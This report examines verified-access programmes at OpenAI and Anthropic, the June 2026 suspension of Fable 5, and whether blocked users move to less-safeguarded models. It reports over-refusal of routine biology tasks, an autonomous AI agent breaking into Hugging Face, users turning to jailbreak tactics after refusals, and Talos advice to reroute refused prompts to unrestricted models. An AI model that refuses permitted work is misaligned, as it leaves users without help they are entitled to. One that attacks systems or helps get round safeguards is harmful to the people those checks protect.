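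Many programmers need neither level. jakubfras, a security practitioner whom OpenAI admitted, points out in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that people can start scanning their own code without joining an enterprise programme.

### Anthropic's cyber programmes

From April 2026, Anthropic ran two access programmes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals fewer blocks on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 6 October 2026) announced a new version of the second programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing into this new version.

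Defense Access covers much the same work as Daybreak Blue. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for this tier, and Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators that they don't need it.

The table compares the two companies' programmes.

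| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: individuals and organisations. Red: organisations only. | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only. |
| Evidence required | Blue, for individuals: government ID and a physical security key. Red: stronger verification. | Defense: photo ID, plus business details for organisations. Red Team: proof of testing work. Specialized: authority to test critical systems. |
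| What it unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some older models. Red: fewer refusals on newer models too, plus cyber models. | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with more kinds of work allowed at higher tiers |
| What stays blocked | Unauthorised testing, and some requests that look offensive or ambiguous | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, among others |
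| Time to a decision | No target on its help pages | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, currently longer. Specialized: no target. |
| After a rejection | Sometimes another attempt. Support staff can't override the decision. | A new application after seven days |
| Published results | Approximate number of members | Number of flaws that Glasswing partners found |

For individuals, the tiers differ most in which models they cover. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Since individuals can't apply for Red, an independent researcher normally has no way to get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic gives individuals with Defense Access its most capable model, Mythos, but only for defensive work.

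Anthropic also sensibly shortens the wait by giving an organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one access to the lower tier while the review continues. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI says its support staff can't tell rejected applicants which check they failed.

The published results measure security work, not friction. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) repeats Anthropic's count of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing partners and cautions that verified vulnerabilities aren't necessarily fixed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. To judge the effect on legitimate users, outsiders would need to know how many the companies reject and how much less often the safeguards block those they admit. Neither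 company's help pages give these figures.

### Access for biologists

The Cyber Verification Program loosens only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help a virologist. Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic developed this program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

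Anthropic also sells a discounted plan for scientists, which is easy to confuse with the access programme. A lab's principal investigator has to apply and can then add the other researchers. The plan changes only the price, and it didn't lift the block on professional biology.

OpenAI is more restrictive about who can apply. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it grants access. A biologist at a small start-up without such an agreement would have to use the standard models, whose safeguards OpenAI acknowledges can create "high friction for some researchers".

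### One researcher's application to OpenAI

Suppose an independent researcher looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the people who maintain it. ChatGPT often refuses to help her confirm that a flaw is real, so she applies for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI sets out these steps for individuals:

1. She needs a paid plan and must be at least 18.
2. She turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to sign in. At least one has to be a physical security key, a small device that holds a cryptographic secret. A passkey on her phone can be the other.
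3. She saves recovery keys. OpenAI signs her out of all her devices, and she can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message.
4. She verifies her identity.
5. She selects the physical key that she will use for Daybreak, which is a separate step from registering it for sign-in.
6. She checks the result. OpenAI may still reject her after she has completed everything.

An outside firm, Persona, verifies users' identities. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this includes a government ID check, "know your customer" checks like those at a bank, and signals such as the health of the user's device.

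Verification connects the account to a real person once, while the physical key makes it harder for someone else to take over the account later. The precaution makes sense because an account with fewer refusals is worth stealing, but it also adds ways for her to be denied access or lose it. The key must have current certification and identify its model to OpenAI during registration. Two models made by TrustKey don't qualify. If she loses her keys, she can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. If she loses the recovery keys as well, she may lose the account permanently.

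Anthropic's approval process can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. This was under the earlier version of the programme, and one case can't show how long applicants usually wait.

### Why approved users still meet blocks

Suppose OpenAI approves the researcher. She sends the same request again and gets another refusal. OpenAI lists several possible reasons:

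- She hasn't switched Daybreak on. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the switch is off by default.
- She has chosen a model that keeps its standard safeguards under Blue.
- She is using the wrong account or API project. Approval applies only to particular ones.
- Her request looks offensive, high-risk or too ambiguous, so a safeguard still stops it.
- The model itself declines. Daybreak can reduce blocks by the surrounding system, but refusals that the model learned in training may remain.

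She can fix the first three herself. For the other two, she can rephrase the request or write to support. But OpenAI tells users not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them, so her message may lack the details that would show why her request was legitimate.

She can also lose access after approval. If she turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key, she has to fix the problem, verify her identity again and reapply. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

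Organisations can also lose access by exceeding a user limit. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, and every administrator in Anthropic's API console counts towards that limit. A firm that assigns 74 testers and has two other administrators is over the limit, and all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Anthropic also warns that members will still have some permitted work blocked while it improves the safeguards.

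### Time, money and privacy

Whether verification is worth the trouble depends on how often a user would otherwise meet blocks. Let *F* be the one-off cost of applying, *q* the chance of approval, *r* the share of blocks that approval removes, *n* the number of wrongful blocks a month and *c* the cost of each. The expected time to recover the cost, in months, is

*F* / (*q* · *r* · *n* · *c*)

The published sources give none of these values, so these figures are assumptions. The researcher spends two hours on the application, with her time valued at $30 an hour, and buys two keys at $40 each, one as a backup, so *F* is $140. She has a 70% chance of approval, approval would remove half of her blocks, and each block costs her $10.

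| Wrongful blocks a month | Expected saving a month | Time to recover $140 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $70 | 2 months |
| 8 | $28 | 5 months |
| 1 | $3.50 | 40 months |

Access tiers help the most affected users, such as full-time security researchers, who have good reason to apply. They leave much of the friction for occasional users in place. A programmer who meets one block a month probably doesn't have good reason to apply, and will put up with the blocks or ask elsewhere. A more accurate classifier is the better remedy for occasional users because it doesn't require an application.

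The calculation leaves out the subscription, which the researcher may be paying for anyway. Anthropic's programme also requires a paid plan, and Pro subscribers have to buy credits separately to use Mythos. OpenAI subsidises some access for nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

Organisations can face a much larger burden. To get Red Team Access, a firm has to confirm that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in, controls its employees' devices, restricts outbound network traffic and runs background checks. A bank probably does all this already, but a five-person testing firm may have to set up much of it to apply.

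Loss of privacy is harder to measure. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. A security researcher's prompts may describe unfixed flaws, so a leak of the stored data could also harm other people. Joining OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change a customer's existing data-retention settings.

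Even a limited ID requirement can provoke strong opposition. Gizmodo reported outrage in June after Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow age or identity checks "in certain circumstances". Some people saw the change as a step towards an internet where large technology companies decide who gets access. Users with this objection may refuse verification even if it takes only a minute.

### Who is likely to be left out

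A freelance penetration tester does work that belongs in the higher tiers, but neither company lets individuals apply for them. If she registered a company, Anthropic would accept one strong proof in the firm's name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without one, the firm would need at least two testers with offensive-security certifications, which rules out a one-person firm, as well as a registration at least a year old and a recent report, contract or client reference.

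Anthropic's standard approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm needs a second approval to work on clients' systems, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

Students have fewer ways to show that they can be trusted. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and considers whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours people with a track record. Anthropic lets universities apply, so the students in Campbell and colleagues' defence competition could get access through their universities. A student studying on their own would have to apply as an individual and pay for a plan.

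People without accepted documents may fail the identity check. Anthropic accepts a passport, driving licence or national identity card, but not a photocopy. A refugee whose papers are with the immigration authorities might have no document to submit. The name on a researcher's evidence should also match the person Anthropic verifies, so researchers who publish under a pseudonym would have to reveal that it is theirs or leave that work out.

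Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve an account where it is unavailable, however good the applicant's evidence. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only some US organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to include foreign partners.

An employee can't use a company-managed account for the individual route, because Advanced Account Security isn't available for those accounts. If her employer hasn't applied, she has to persuade it to apply or use a personal account, which the employer may forbid for confidential code.

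Nobody seems to have counted any of these groups. People who never apply won't appear in rejection rates, just as buyers who couldn't pass a payment challenge don't.

### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Because the company couldn't tell which customers were foreign nationals, it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

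The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that the technique was narrow and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate. In its tests, even Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could write the one exploit demonstration in the report. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

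Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, though customers of the large cloud platforms waited longer. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic added the stricter cyber classifier and promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

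A working nationality check could have spared American users most of this disruption. Suppose a passport check takes ten minutes of a user's time, worth $5 at $30 an hour. The suspension lasted about 18 days, so an American would have been better off with the check if she valued using Fable 5 instead of Anthropic's next-best model at more than 28 cents a day. Many people who used it at work probably did. The early return of Mythos 5 also suggests that identifying customers helps, since the government first restored access for a group of identified US organisations, though it may also have given them priority because they were defending important software.

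Checking everyone in advance would still not have been worth it. At ten minutes each, 200 million users would have spent 33 million hours, worth about $1 billion, and foreign users would have lost access anyway. An optional check would have cost far less, because only people who wanted protection from such an order would have taken it.

The check would also have had to confirm nationality. A driving licence can confirm a person's name or age, but foreign residents can hold one too. Gizmodo thought Anthropic's new ID checks were unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Such controls would keep a company within the law, but nationality is a crude measure of risk. The June order would have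 allowed access for an American criminal with a passport but not for a German hospital's security team.

### What each kind of check can establish

Developers can base access on several kinds of evidence, and the current programmes combine them.

| What the developer checks | Example | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport and selfie | Who is responsible for the account | The person's intentions |
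| Profession | Security certification | That the person has a reason to ask | Skilled people without certificates, and professionals who misuse their access |
| Organisation | Business registration, audit report | That someone supervises the users | Independent workers, and dishonest employees |
| Account history | Age of the account, earlier flags | Whether past use looked harmful | New users, and attackers who wait |
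| Single request | Safety classifier | Whether the request looks harmful | The purpose of a dual-use request |

Identity checks work partly by making bans harder to evade. Anthropic says that companies copying its models often use thousands of fake accounts, which would be much harder if each account needed a real person's passport. Evidence about a person's profession instead changes the probability that an ambiguous request is harmful.

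If an exploit would do $100,000 of expected harm in the wrong hands and each wrongful block costs $10, the developer should block requests for it when the chance of harm exceeds one in 10,000, the threshold worked out earlier. If one in 1,000 unverified people who request the exploit is malicious, but only one in 100,000 certified testers is, the developer should block the unverified users and answer the testers, even though the requests are identical. If the harm were $1 billion, the threshold would be so low that the developer should block both groups. This helps explain why some activities stay off limits at every tier, and why companies are slower to open up biology.

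Under transaction risk analysis, a payment firm's permissions depend on its measured fraud rate, whereas the AI programmes rely mainly on evidence applicants provide at the start. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations, but neither company's help pages give a misuse rate at which a tier would gain or lose permissions.

A developer could try to copy the payment rule by measuring confirmed misuse per session. Rare misuse makes this difficult for small users. If a customer has *N* independent sessions with no misuse, the highest misuse rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

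3 / *N*

To show a rate below one in 100,000, a customer therefore needs about 300,000 clean sessions. A red team of 75 people, each running 20 sessions a day, would complete them in 200 working days. One independent researcher at the same pace would need 60 years.

Pooling sessions across a tier would make the rule more practical. If 1,000 members each had 20 sessions a day, together they would reach 300,000 sessions in 15 working days, and the developer could relax the tier's safeguards for everyone in it. Careful members would then depend on the conduct of careless ones, as careful shops do when they share an acquirer. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect misuse. Cardholders often notice and report stolen payments, but a session in which someone gets help with an attack may look legitimate.

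## Do blocked users move to less safe providers?

Some blocked users do move to less safe providers, at least for the task that was blocked, but nobody has published a count. The effect on safety depends on how many leave, where they go, and how much more harm they do or suffer there. The evidence for AI is thin, and the best measurements of this kind of behaviour come from US laws requiring age checks on adult websites. After those laws took effect, people got around the block for most of the affected browsing, and about a fifth of it moved to sites that ignored the law.

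### Diversion and total risk

The diversion rate is the share of blocked requests that users take to another provider. A safeguard's net effect on risk has one term for malicious requests and another for legitimate ones:

change in risk = *N*ₘ(*d*ₘ*H*′ − *H*) + *N*ₗ*d*ₗ*k*

- *N*ₘ and *N*ₗ are the numbers of malicious and legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks.
- *d*ₘ and *d*ₗ are the diversion rates of the two groups.
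- *H* is the expected harm if the first provider had answered a malicious request, and *H*′ is the expected harm once the attacker takes it elsewhere.
- *k* is the extra risk when a legitimate task moves, for example because the new provider leaks data or its model writes insecure code.

If no attacker moves to another provider, the safeguard prevents *H* for every malicious request it blocks. An attacker who moves and gets equally good help cancels that benefit. The malicious term becomes positive only if attackers do more harm after moving, perhaps because the first provider would have noticed and banned them. The formula leaves out defenders who give up on a task, though giving up can also raise risk if it leaves a software flaw unfixed.

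All the numbers in the following example are assumptions. A safeguard blocks 100 malicious and 10,000 legitimate requests a month, and *H* is $10,000.

| Where users go | *d*ₘ | *H*′ | *d*ₗ | *k* | Malicious term | Legitimate term | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally careful provider | 50% | $500 | 10% | $0 | −$975,000 | $0 | −$975,000 |
| A weaker model with few safeguards | 50% | $6,000 | 10% | $5 | −$700,000 | +$5,000 | −$695,000 |
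| An equally capable model with no safeguards | 95% | $10,000 | 20% | $50 | −$50,000 | +$100,000 | +$50,000 |

If blocked users move to the weaker model, each diverted legitimate request would have to add $700 of risk to cancel the safeguard's benefit. If they move to the equally capable model, the total rises mainly because attackers lose almost nothing by switching. The result therefore depends most on what malicious users do, and no one seems to have measured how often they switch providers.

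### What people do after a refusal

Many users who are refused try again on the same service. Kireyev, who found in chat logs that refusals often made users less likely to continue, also used a language model to classify the 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% retried or reworded the request. Another 20% used jailbreak tactics such as role play or threats, compared with 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer. These shares cover only the users who kept writing. The others may have gone to another provider, done the work by hand or lost interest, and chat logs from one service don't record which.

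Refusals are also a small part of what annoys people about chatbots. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in one public collection of conversations and less than 1% in another. Users were more likely to complain about a poor answer than about a refusal. If people switch providers for the same reasons they complain, refusals cause little of the switching overall, though they could cause much of it among security researchers or virologists.

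Surveys suggest that users can easily switch assistants. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed a smaller group, recruited mostly through technology forums, and found that 82% used at least two. A user with two assistants can take a blocked question to the other one in seconds without cancelling anything, so subscription figures would miss most of this switching.

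Most people who leave one large provider probably go to another. In Zou's survey, 58% of users had ChatGPT as their main assistant, 25% Gemini, 7% Claude and 0.6% the Chinese model DeepSeek. If people leaving Claude chose among the other assistants in proportion to these shares, about 92% would go to ChatGPT or Gemini and fewer than 1% to DeepSeek.

But people who leave because of a block, unlike typical leavers, have a reason to look for a provider that blocks less. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, over-refusal and censorship were the second most common frustration, with 26 of 170 answers. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. Only 26 Grok users answered, and neither survey links a particular refusal to a change of provider.

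### Traffic during the June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 looks like a natural test because a leading model became unavailable overnight. Four days later, Stokel-Walker (2026) warned in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that companies might turn to weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor.

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked for this shift in data from OpenRouter, which software developers use to send requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. Over the same period, the share held by Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

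The data don't support that conclusion well. Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, in the same week, and the daily figures suggest the release mattered more than the suspension. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM models handled about 50 billion tokens, below their earlier daily average of 63 billion. The figure jumped to 262 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2.

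The starting point of zero also can't be right, because 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2% of the traffic. The companies' shares add up to almost 100% before the suspension but only 95% at the end, so part of Anthropic's decline may come from a change in what the analysis counted.

The trade publication Forkast argued that restrictions like the June order push users towards cheaper foreign models. On OpenRouter, though, five Chinese companies together had between 66% and 68% of the traffic in every week of June, before and during the suspension. GLM seems to have gained largely at the expense of other Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can change models by editing a line of code, and many choose on price, so their choices are a poor guide to what hospitals or students would do.

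### An organisation that changed models

The clearest case of diversion comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their requests had to include the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Fortune (2026) later reported that the first models the team tried were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that OpenAI models had carried out the attack.

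This move probably didn't add much risk, and may have reduced it. By running the model itself, Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside its own systems, which would make *k* negative in the formula. The company recommends that other defenders prepare their own model before an incident, but adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face could switch unusually easily because hosting downloadable models is its business, whereas a hospital's security team facing the same block might have had no alternative.

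### The Talos argument

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses the Hugging Face case to argue that defenders should plan for refusals. It calls the time defenders lose to safeguards the "safety penalty". Attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that rarely refuses or remove the safety training from another model. According to Talos, downloadable models have also closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a better model in return.

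Talos therefore advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative under their own control. It describes four ways to do this:

- Run a model on the organisation's own hardware. This gives the most control, but the chips are scarce and the specialists expensive.
- Run a chosen model on rented infrastructure. Dedicated capacity is often in short supply, and shared capacity can bring back the provider's safeguards.
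- Keep using a leading model but automatically send refused prompts to a smaller, unrestricted one. The two models may interpret the same prompt differently.
- Share a model across an industry. Members would have to agree on rules, and in a crisis they would all need it at once.

The automatic rerouting is risky because it raises the organisation's diversion rate to nearly 100% and sends on correctly refused requests along with those refused by mistake. A dishonest employee's request for malware would also reach the unrestricted model unless the organisation had its own safeguards, which Talos says organisations should have.

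Cisco sells security products to the kind of teams Talos is advising, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them to build more of their own defences. Talos also gives no refusal rates. It says state-sponsored attackers moved to self-hosted models after AI companies banned them. This would be direct evidence of malicious diversion, but Talos doesn't name a group or say how many moved.

### What a leaver gives up

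In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind the leading ones. Fortune (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

The gap may be smaller in security work. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 outperformed Claude Code at detecting vulnerabilities. It also quotes developers who found GLM-5.2's reasoning circular and error-prone, so results on one kind of task may not carry over to others.

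A blocked user has already lost the leading model's answer, so she compares the downloadable model with whatever she would get by staying. If her question falls back to Opus 5, a somewhat weaker model elsewhere offers her little, whereas almost any model that answers is better than a refusal. Fallback should therefore drive fewer users to other providers than refusal does. Fallback didn't help Hugging Face, because Opus also refused much of the work.

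The gap determines how long a block hinders an attacker. If downloadable models reach Fable 5's level in six months, even a perfect safeguard on Fable 5 imposes a delay of about six months on an attacker who is willing to switch. Defenders can use that time to fix flaws, but *H*′ rises towards *H* as the other models improve.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, laws in 25 US states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example by asking for government ID. Some sites complied and others ignored the laws. Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers could compare people who faced the restrictions with people who did not yet face them.

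Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used data on Google searches. For states with a law, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of states without one, a method called synthetic control. They also registered their main analysis in advance, so that they couldn't pick the version with the most striking result. Three months after the laws took effect:

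- searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower
- searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher
- searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, were 23.6% higher

These percentages show the direction of the shift but not the diversion rate. Each has a different base, so a 48% rise for one site could represent far fewer searches than a 51% fall for another. People can also visit a site without searching for it, and Google assigns searches to states by internet address, which a VPN changes.

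*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users. Software on each user's device recorded the time spent on every site, whether or not the user had a VPN. The table shows how time spent on the 25 most popular adult sites changed.

| What happened to the time | Per 100 hours before the restrictions | Share of time at complying sites |
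|---|---|---|
| Already at non-complying sites | 50 hours | |
| Continued at complying sites, probably through VPNs | 30 hours | about 60% |
| Moved to non-complying sites | 10 hours | about 20% |
| Stopped | 10 hours | about 20% |

The diversion rate was therefore about 20%. Almost all of the diverted time went to the two largest non-complying sites, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. Getting around the block was three times as common as moving to a non-complying site, but it has its own risks. The Phoenix Center's study of these laws pointed out that some VPNs, especially free ones, endanger users' privacy and security.

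Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in restricted states still spent on blocked sites, and they couldn't see private browsing. Most of the devices were desktop computers, and the estimates cover only the first two months after each restriction. All the users were adults, so the study doesn't directly measure how the laws affected the minors they were meant to stop.

The laws also differ from an AI safeguard because in most of these states Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone instead of checking ages. That is more like the suspension of Fable 5 than like a classifier, which blocks only some questions. An AI user who has one question in a hundred blocked has less reason to leave than a visitor who loses the whole site. But the AI user may already have a second assistant open and can ask the blocked question there with little effort.

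### Reasons to expect little added risk

A blocked AI user can stay with the same provider in several ways. She can reword the question, as most of those who kept typing in Kireyev's logs did. Many people will also accept a fallback answer if it is good enough.

Others stay because they prefer the model or because it already has information about them. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, describes a bird enthusiast who kept using Gemini for his hobby because it already had information about it. He thought he could spend a day giving Claude the same information but found the idea "just too annoying". This kind of attachment probably matters less for a professional with a deadline, who can paste one technical question into any model.

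Moving also adds no risk when the second provider is as careful as the first. In Stripe's survey, about half of the shoppers who abandoned a purchase completed it with a competitor, which under the European rules would have to apply the same payment checks. In Ardizzi's Italian data, some cardholders may have switched to prepaid cards, most of which lacked 3-D Secure. Moving from Claude to ChatGPT is closer to the Stripe case, and moving to an unrestricted downloadable model is closer to the Italian one.

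The argument that blocked users stay with their provider is weakest for professionals whose whole field is blocked. Rewording a request won't help a virologist much if the classifier is meant to stop virology, and a weaker model may not be good enough for her work. The argument is also weak for malicious users, who have no loyalty to a careful provider and may look for a careless one.

### Data that would settle the question

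A sudden change in one provider's classifier would be a better test than the June suspension. Anthropic's August update to its biology safeguards is a good candidate because the model stayed the same. If blocked biologists had been taking their questions to other providers, they should have brought some of them back to Anthropic after the update.

A researcher could measure this in four steps:

1. Count biology questions at other providers in the weeks before and after 6 August.
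2. Count questions on unaffected subjects, such as history, at the same providers, to remove general growth in traffic.
3. Find out how many fewer biology questions Anthropic blocked after the update.
4. Divide the fall in biology questions elsewhere, relative to the other subjects, by the fall in blocked questions at Anthropic.

If Anthropic blocked 85,000 fewer biology questions a week, and other providers received 8,500 fewer than expected from the trend in other subjects, the diversion rate would be 10%. The update reached Anthropic's own apps before it reached the large cloud platforms, so a researcher could also check whether traffic from cloud customers changed later, as it should have if the classifier was the cause.

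OpenRouter and companies that manage several models for their staff can see requests to competing providers, so they could study much of this switching without the providers' help. They would need to sort requests by subject, which raises privacy concerns, and their users are not typical. A browsing panel like the one Brown and colleagues used would cover more ordinary users, but it would record only which AI sites they visited and for how long. Neither source would include questions people ask models running on their own computers, which are the destination that matters most for risk.

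Measuring malicious diversion would require different data. Providers could compare the accounts they ban for serious misuse to see how many of the same people appear at another company, and investigators could record which model an attacker used and which ones had refused first. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it. Even a few dozen well-documented cases would give a first estimate of *d*ₘ, though it would miss attackers who switch and never get caught.

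## How far do the payment lessons hold for AI?

Card payments are a good guide to measuring a safeguard, but not to deciding how strict it should be. A bank eventually finds out how much fraud its checks missed and can compare that amount with lost sales. An AI developer may never find out what its safeguards prevented, and the worst misuse could do far more harm than anything in the payment figures. The comparison works better for ordinary cybercrime than for biological misuse.

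### The size and visibility of the harm

Card fraud is common, and most cases are small. Cologgi reports that the average fraudulent payment on Italian-issued cards was between €68 and €86 from 2019 to 2021, when the average card payment was around €50. Card limits cap the loss, and the cardholder can see the charge on her statement. Her bank often refunds it, though less reliably than many shoppers assume. Customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024 and, according to PwC Legal, 26% of e-money losses.

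Biological misuse may leave no such trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application, which the company's classifier blocked in May. A military research institute was to carry out the project, which aimed to find mutations that make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Chikungunya already circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Investigators might not realise that an attack had taken place, let alone that the attackers had used an AI model.

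The rarity of catastrophes also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. Suppose a classifier halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of a century without a catastrophe rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a hundred years without one would be almost no evidence that the classifier works. In Italy, by contrast, the fall in card fraud was visible after a year.

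Much AI misuse is closer to card fraud. Anthropic also describes criminals who used Claude to steal companies' customer data and then demanded money. Those victims knew about the theft because the criminals told them, and they could add up what it cost. But victims usually can't tell which model the attackers used, or whether the attackers would have succeeded without one.

### What a block teaches the developer

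Banks learn about both kinds of error through their normal business. When a customer disputes a charge, her bank learns that it probably let a fraud through, and when she passes a challenge, it learns that its suspicion was probably wrong. The bank remains unsure only about the people who give up at the challenge, which is why nobody has a reliable count of lost purchases.

A fallback to a weaker model gives the developer much less information. The student who asked about flu vaccines gets an answer from Opus and moves on, and nothing she does afterwards proves that she was a student. Even rewording the question successfully wouldn't prove it, because an attacker could do the same.

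Even a long investigation may not establish a user's intent. Anthropic published five biology cases it considered worrying enough to report, and in all five the users were working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. One was redesigning toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. This instruction could indicate a weapons programme or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work. Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. These cases are a poor sample of blocked users, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

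One way around the problem is to write test requests whose purpose is known in advance. For LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

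The two rates rose and fell together (r = 0.91), which LatchBio takes as evidence that safeguards react to wording. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen", while the experts deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. The test therefore overstates how badly safeguards would sort a typical mixture of requests, but a careful attacker would avoid those words too. Most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused 4%.

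### Identity is weaker evidence of a harmless purpose

A card payment is usually legitimate if the person paying is the cardholder, so checking identity is nearly enough. A virologist who proves her profession to an AI provider shows that she has a reason to ask about viruses, but she would have the same reason if she worked for a weapons programme. A check on profession would probably have approved all five groups of scientists in Anthropic's cases.

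In computer security, authorisation can fill part of the gap. Anthropic writes that a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission. A client can confirm that it hired a tester to attack its own network. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because the institution that authorises an experiment may itself be the source of concern.

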